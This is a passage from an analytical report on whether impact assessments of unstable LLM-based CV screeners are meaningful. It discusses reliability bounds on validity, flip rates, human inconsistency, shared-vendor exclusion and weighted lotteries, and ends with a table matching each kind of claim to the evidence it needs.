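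| Adverse impact ratio | 0.84 for group B, 95% interval 0.77–0.92 |
| Spread across prompts | 0.74–0.91 over six versions of the instructions |
| Result | Fails the 5% overall limit |
| Expiry | March 13 next year, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

The flip rates for rewording and reordering include the noise found when the same prompt is repeated. Rewording adds 2.7 points to the rate for repeats, and reordering adds 0.6. The adverse impact ratio comes from the recorded decisions on all 10,000 applicants, 5,000 from each group. Its interval includes 0.80, so the report shouldn't present a pass under the four-fifths rule as certain. With 1,000 applicants per group, the highest and lowest ratios from six repeats of a single prompt would typically differ by about 0.10, so a range of 0.17 across prompts suggests that the wording matters.

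The assessor should also state how many answers the software couldn't parse, what share of applicants went to a recruiter, and whether anyone changed a limit after seeing the results. The International Network recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs, along with the version of the test code.

The expiry entry has to list conditions that someone can check. IMDA recommends testing again at scheduled reviews, in response to user feedback and after significant changes to the application. For this screener, the result could expire after a year, or sooner if the snapshot or the instructions change, the monthly check on stored cases detects a change, or more than 25% of applicants score between 56 and 64. The report should also name the person at the employer who watches for these events and can suspend the screener until a new test is complete.

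## Whether an assessment of an unstable system means anything

Whether an assessment of an unstable system means anything depends on what the assessment claims. If a screening model offers an interview on Monday and rejects the same CV on Tuesday, a sceptic may think that even a careful, fully reported test is pointless. Such instability can invalidate a claim about one applicant, but it may barely affect a count of past decisions.

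### The case from measurement theory

Psychologists have long held that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a thermometer that shows a healthy person's temperature as normal, then as a high fever, then as well below normal. Nobody could use it to detect a fever, however good the theory behind it.

The rule has an exact form. Suppose each score is a true score, meaning the average over endless runs, plus random error. If the true scores have a variance of 64 and the errors a variance of 36, the reliability is 64 ÷ (64 + 36), or 0.64. Validity here means the correlation between the score and something it should predict, such as later job performance. Even if the true scores tracked performance perfectly, the errors would dilute the correlation to the ratio of the standard deviations, 8 ÷ 10. In general:

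validity ≤ √reliability

A reliability of 0.64 therefore caps validity at 0.80, and a reliability of 0.40 caps it at about 0.63.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, extends the argument to a whole evaluation of an AI system. Writing the tasks, simulating the users and scoring the results can each introduce errors, so Caban multiplies the shares of valid signal left after each stage. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and doesn't conclude that evaluation is worthless. To address the problem, Caban proposes that where scores decide deployment or compliance, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, should be at least 0.80. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

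Caban wrote this standard for raters, but it also works for two runs of a screener. With a selection rate *s* and a flip rate *F*, alpha is close to 1 − *F* ÷ [2*s*(1 − *s*)]. The invented employer's screener in the previous section selects 16% of applicants and has a flip rate of 5.4%, so its alpha is 0.80. It would just about meet the standard, but one in six of the people it invited to interview would not be invited on a second run.

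### What the bound leaves out

Test–retest reliability does set an upper limit on validity, but high reliability does not guarantee high validity. Norman and colleagues measured a test–retest reliability of 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B on one benchmark, which would allow almost perfect validity. Yet swapping the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on that benchmark and 37% on a second. The same swap changed only 2–4% of the verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, although their test–retest reliability was slightly lower.

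The bound is also misleading when it is calculated from the wrong reliability figure. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a common coefficient that needs only one run and measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. Someone who took the result, 0.522, for the model's reliability would cap its validity at 0.72. But KR-20 for the correct verdicts was 0.523, so the same reasoning would also cap a perfect marker's validity at 0.72.

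That low figure was mostly due to the answers and the checklists. In Zhu's simulations, a marker with a fixed error rate of 4.72% could have a reliability anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. An assessor who wants to apply the bound to a screener should therefore use a reliability figure from repeated runs on applicants who resemble the real ones.

A more basic limit is that the bound concerns the screener as a measure of applicants, while an impact assessment measures the screener itself. A thermometer whose readings fluctuate is useless for diagnosing a fever, but a technician can still measure precisely how much they fluctuate.

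### Definite rates from a random system

Suppose an employer holds a lottery that gives every applicant a 20% chance of an interview. The results of two draws would be unrelated, so the reliability is zero, and the result can't predict anything about an applicant. Yet the assessor knows without a test that the expected selection rate is 20% for each of the two groups being compared.

A screener with random elements is a more complicated lottery. While its version, instructions and settings stay the same, each applicant has a fixed chance of passing, and a group's expected selection rate is the average of those chances. Independent noise averages out in a large group, so with 5,000 applicants and a flip rate of 10%, the actual rate would typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of that average. The group figure can therefore be reliable even when individual decisions are unstable. In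 the complaints study, for example, Priest found payment gaps within half a point, although 2.6–6.3% of pairs of styles got different payment decisions.

This refutes the broadest sceptical claim, that nobody can assess an unstable system. But it depends on each applicant's decision being a separate draw and on the chances of each outcome staying the same.

Decisions about different applicants are not independent when the system uses the same instructions for all of them. Lin describes a study by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. A similar edit to a screener's instructions would affect all 5,000 applicants together, so testing more applicants wouldn't average out its effect. A defender could redefine the system's rate as the average over all reasonable wordings. That average exists,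 but applicants face the rate for the wording in use when they apply, even if it is the harshest.

The chances also change after an update. Lin concludes that evidence of reliability stops being valid with each new version. Talenteria's reply to Privacy International implied the same.

The expected rate also depends on who the applicants are and how they write. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested models as judges on text with surface changes, such as altered punctuation or added social-media fillers. One informal style changed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, while single changes of this kind affected only about 2% of a GPT model's. Different varieties of informal English had nearly the same effect, so the departure from edited standard English seems to have mattered more than the particular words. If an assessor tests only polished CVs, the rate may not hold for people who write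 informally.

Simulated applicants may not solve this. Caban describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared real customers with language models playing customers. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The agent also served speakers of African American Vernacular English less well, and the simulations predicted results for these speakers less accurately.

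### People are inconsistent too

An employer might answer that its recruiters are no more consistent than the model. There is good evidence that skilled people disagree, even on decisions far more serious than hiring. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 written cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than 3.5 years on average, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. The judges agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three of the cases, UChicago News reports.

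Interviewers disagree as well. *Employment Interview Reliability*, which pools 125 estimates covering 32,428 people, found an average reliability of 0.74 when interviewers sat on a panel together and 0.44 when they interviewed separately. Panel members hear the same answers, so the higher figure doesn't reflect differences in the questions or in the candidate's performance from one interview to the next. The measurement bound applies to people too, so with a reliability of 0.44, the validity of one separate interview can be at most 0.66.

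These figures come from comparing different people. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* instead compared 65 document examiners with themselves, by giving them some sets of handwriting a second time after dozens of others. The examiners repeated their exact conclusion 68% of the time, came within one category of it 92% of the time, and completely reversed it 1% of the time. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* lists similar findings from medicine, finance and weather forecasting.

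For recruiters, the evidence is much weaker. Kickresume, a company that sells CV-writing software, showed recruiters some CVs twice without telling them. According to Digital Journal, the recruiters had only a 40% chance of selecting a candidate they had previously judged suitable. That number is hard to believe, because Kickresume also reports an average kappa of 0.49 between recruiters. If recruiters select at similar rates, that kappa implies at least a 49% chance that a different recruiter would select the same candidate, which is higher than the reported chance that the same recruiter would. An employer should measure how consistent its own recruiters are before relying on a figure like this.

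Human inconsistency also resembles the software's in being greatest in borderline cases. *Inconsistencies in rater-based assessments mainly affect borderline candidates* reports that examiners who watched recorded exam performances were least consistent about candidates near the pass mark.

But some human disagreement is useful. *Why do reviewers disagree?* analyses 134,000 reviews of grant applications and finds that disagreement came mostly from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, and less from some reviewers being harsher than others. Part of this disagreement reflects complementary expertise, so a funder gains something by asking two people. Two runs of one model draw on the same knowledge, so their disagreement doesn't have this benefit.

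Comparing the system with people therefore removes the demand for perfect stability and gives the assessor a benchmark. If an employer's recruiters reverse 10% of their own decisions and the screener reverses 5%, the screener is more stable. It may still not be good enough, and its errors may fall on different people than the recruiters' errors do.

### Whether people can explain themselves

One objection to comparing language models with recruiters is that an applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons. This matters for an appeal, because the recruiter can reconsider if the applicant corrects a mistake. But the ability to give reasons is weaker evidence that a decision was sound, since a recruiter who passes a CV in May and rejects it in June can probably give plausible reasons both times. A language model can do the same, as the conflicting legal answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study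 showed.

The explanations on the two recruitment platforms didn't account for the scores. Talenteria gave one legal officer application 7 out of 10, although its summary listed under three years of relevant experience, against a threshold of seven years, and a lack of depth in human rights. On Manatal, the candidate's score rose from 60% to 70% when Privacy International added a requirement to speak one of the United Nations' official languages, although the CV listed no language skills. The software may have counted English because the CV was in English, but it didn't explain the increase.

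So the need for explanation does favour human decision-makers, mainly because a person can be held to the reasons they give. An employer can provide much of this accountability by making a recruiter answerable for each rejection and letting them overrule the score.

### One model for many employers

The second answer concerns scale. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, use the same hiring vendor, HireVue. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman had earlier argued that the moral problem lies in such scale.

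Creel and Hellman start from the claim that a single arbitrary decision by a private employer doesn't in itself wrong the applicant. An employer that selects people by an irrelevant feature mostly defeats its own purpose, and they find it odd to say that it owes applicants a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. They make exceptions, for example when the employer has promised to use certain criteria, and they treat racial discrimination as wrong for separate reasons.

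Arbitrary decisions can do more harm when many employers use the same tool, or tools built from similar data. An applicant rejected because of one recruiter's strange preference may still be hired by another recruiter, whose preferences differ, but a shared tool that applies a strange criterion can shut the same person out of a whole field. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

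Their argument depends on an algorithm giving the same result for the same input, which many language models don't do. Suppose ten employers use one screener, and it passes a borderline applicant on half of its runs. If each employer runs it separately, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the vendor fixes the seed and the employers use identical instructions, that chance is 50%. Instability can therefore reduce the harm that worries Creel and Hellman.

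Instability does little to help someone the model misjudges consistently. An applicant whom the screener wrongly rejects on 95% of runs has a 60% chance of being rejected ten times out of ten. An assessment for a single employer can't detect these repeated rejections. An assessor would need results from several employers to count the people whom all of them rejected, a measure that Jain and colleagues call the systemic exclusion rate.

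### The case for deliberate lotteries

Some randomness may be desirable if it can spread opportunities. Jain and colleagues take their argument from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a scarce good because of need, merit or desert. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either ignores the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome regards as the next best thing to receiving the good. He adds that a slightly weaker claim shouldn't leave someone with no chance, so the lottery should give stronger claims better odds.

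A weighted lottery between two patients sounds terrible if their chances of survival are 99% and 1%, because the patient with the 1% chance might win, though it sounds reasonable if the chances are 51% and 49%. Jain and colleagues accept this objection, which comes from the philosopher Brad Hooker, and limit the lottery to people near the cut-off. If a programme had room for a quarter of its applicants, the top eighth would get places outright, and the next quarter would enter a weighted draw for the remaining places.

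The loss from such a lottery can be small. Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss data, where the aim was to give job-search help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Of the people chosen strictly by predicted risk, about 63% did stay unemployed that long. The partial lottery lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points. In a separate simulation with more than two decision-makers, a lottery that reduced the expected benefit by 2% cut the systemic exclusion rate by over 20%.

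A fixed ranking is also less precise than it looks. If two candidates' scores differ by less than the margin of error, always choosing the higher one does almost nothing to improve the selection and gives the other candidate no chance.

Lotteries don't suit every decision. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because each defendant's case has to be decided on its own facts, not by comparison with other defendants. The same reasoning applies to a customer with a documented bank error. The bank owes that customer a refund whatever other customers deserve, so a random refusal would be a mistake.

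### Whether accidental instability counts as a lottery

An employer could try to defend an unstable screener as a lottery among near-equal candidates, and it does resemble one. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 60 and a standard error of 4 points, stronger candidates are more likely to pass, and everyone near the cut-off has some chance.

But these odds follow the model's scores, including whatever distorts them. Suppose two equally qualified people average 58 and 62 only because the software reads one CV's layout better. Their chances are then 31% and 69%, whereas a fair lottery would give them equal chances. The person with the awkward layout may also be at the same disadvantage with every employer that uses the software, whereas losing one fair lottery doesn't affect the chances in the next.

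Jain and colleagues give similar reasons for rejecting human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery. Nothing ensures that inconsistent decisions follow the strength of people's claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad luck on marginalised groups. A screener's noise comes with no such assurance either until someone measures it, so accidental instability lacks what makes a lottery fair.

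An employer that wants to choose some applicants at random can hold a lottery. The hypothetical employer has about 1,600 interviews to give. It could invite the roughly 800 applicants who score above 64 and draw the remaining 800 from the 1,900 who score between 56 and 64, giving each about a 40% chance. It should average each applicant's score over several runs before deciding who enters the draw, because otherwise entry would still depend on noise. The employer could publish the odds, and an assessor could check them.

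### What each kind of claim needs

Whether an assessment means anything therefore has to be settled claim by claim.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence of stability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A past period | "From March to August, group B's selection rate was 84% of group A's" | None, but it needs complete records of the decisions people received |
| The current version | "This screener selects both groups at similar rates" | Tests of the deployed configuration on realistic cases, with repeats, and regular checks that nothing has changed |
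| The product in general | "Our software treats groups fairly" | Similar results across versions, instructions, jobs and kinds of applicant |
| One person | "This applicant's rejection reflects weak qualifications" | Repeats and rewordings of that person's case, and evidence that the scores are valid |

An assessment of an unstable system can accurately report its past decisions, because that only requires counting them. Even a pure lottery has definite past results, and if the records include every decision, the count has no sampling error. The risk is that readers will assume the past ratio still holds. To find out whether the gap between groups arose by luck, assessors would also need to rerun the decisions.

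The argument from definite rates holds for the current version if the claim names the configuration and the applicants it covers. One run per person can be enough to estimate the selection rates. Repeated runs show how much noise raises or lowers the ratio of those rates, and therefore what might happen to the ratio if an update removed the noise.

Vendors often make the general claim but rarely have the evidence for it. An audit of one version with one set of instructions is a sample of one, so the number of CVs hardly matters. Suppose a vendor tests five versions and all of them pass. Even if those five were a random sample of its releases, up to 45% of releases could still fail, at 95% confidence. After twelve passes, the upper limit is 22%. Vladimirova and colleagues say they would be reassured about fairness results for generative models by large studies in which the conclusions hold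 across varied prompts and settings, refusals affect groups equally, and reasonable scoring methods agree.

The sceptic's case is strongest against a claim about one person, because the reliability bound applies directly to individual scores. An assessor can still firmly conclude that a rejection depended on chance if ten runs of the same CV produce six interviews and four rejections, and the employer should then reconsider it. Ten rejections would rule out a coin toss but not a consistent error. Zhu's rule is that claims about a model's judgement need either known correct answers or varied wording. Here the applicant needs both a test of whether a reworded CV would pass and someone who knows the job to check whether the screener misread the original.
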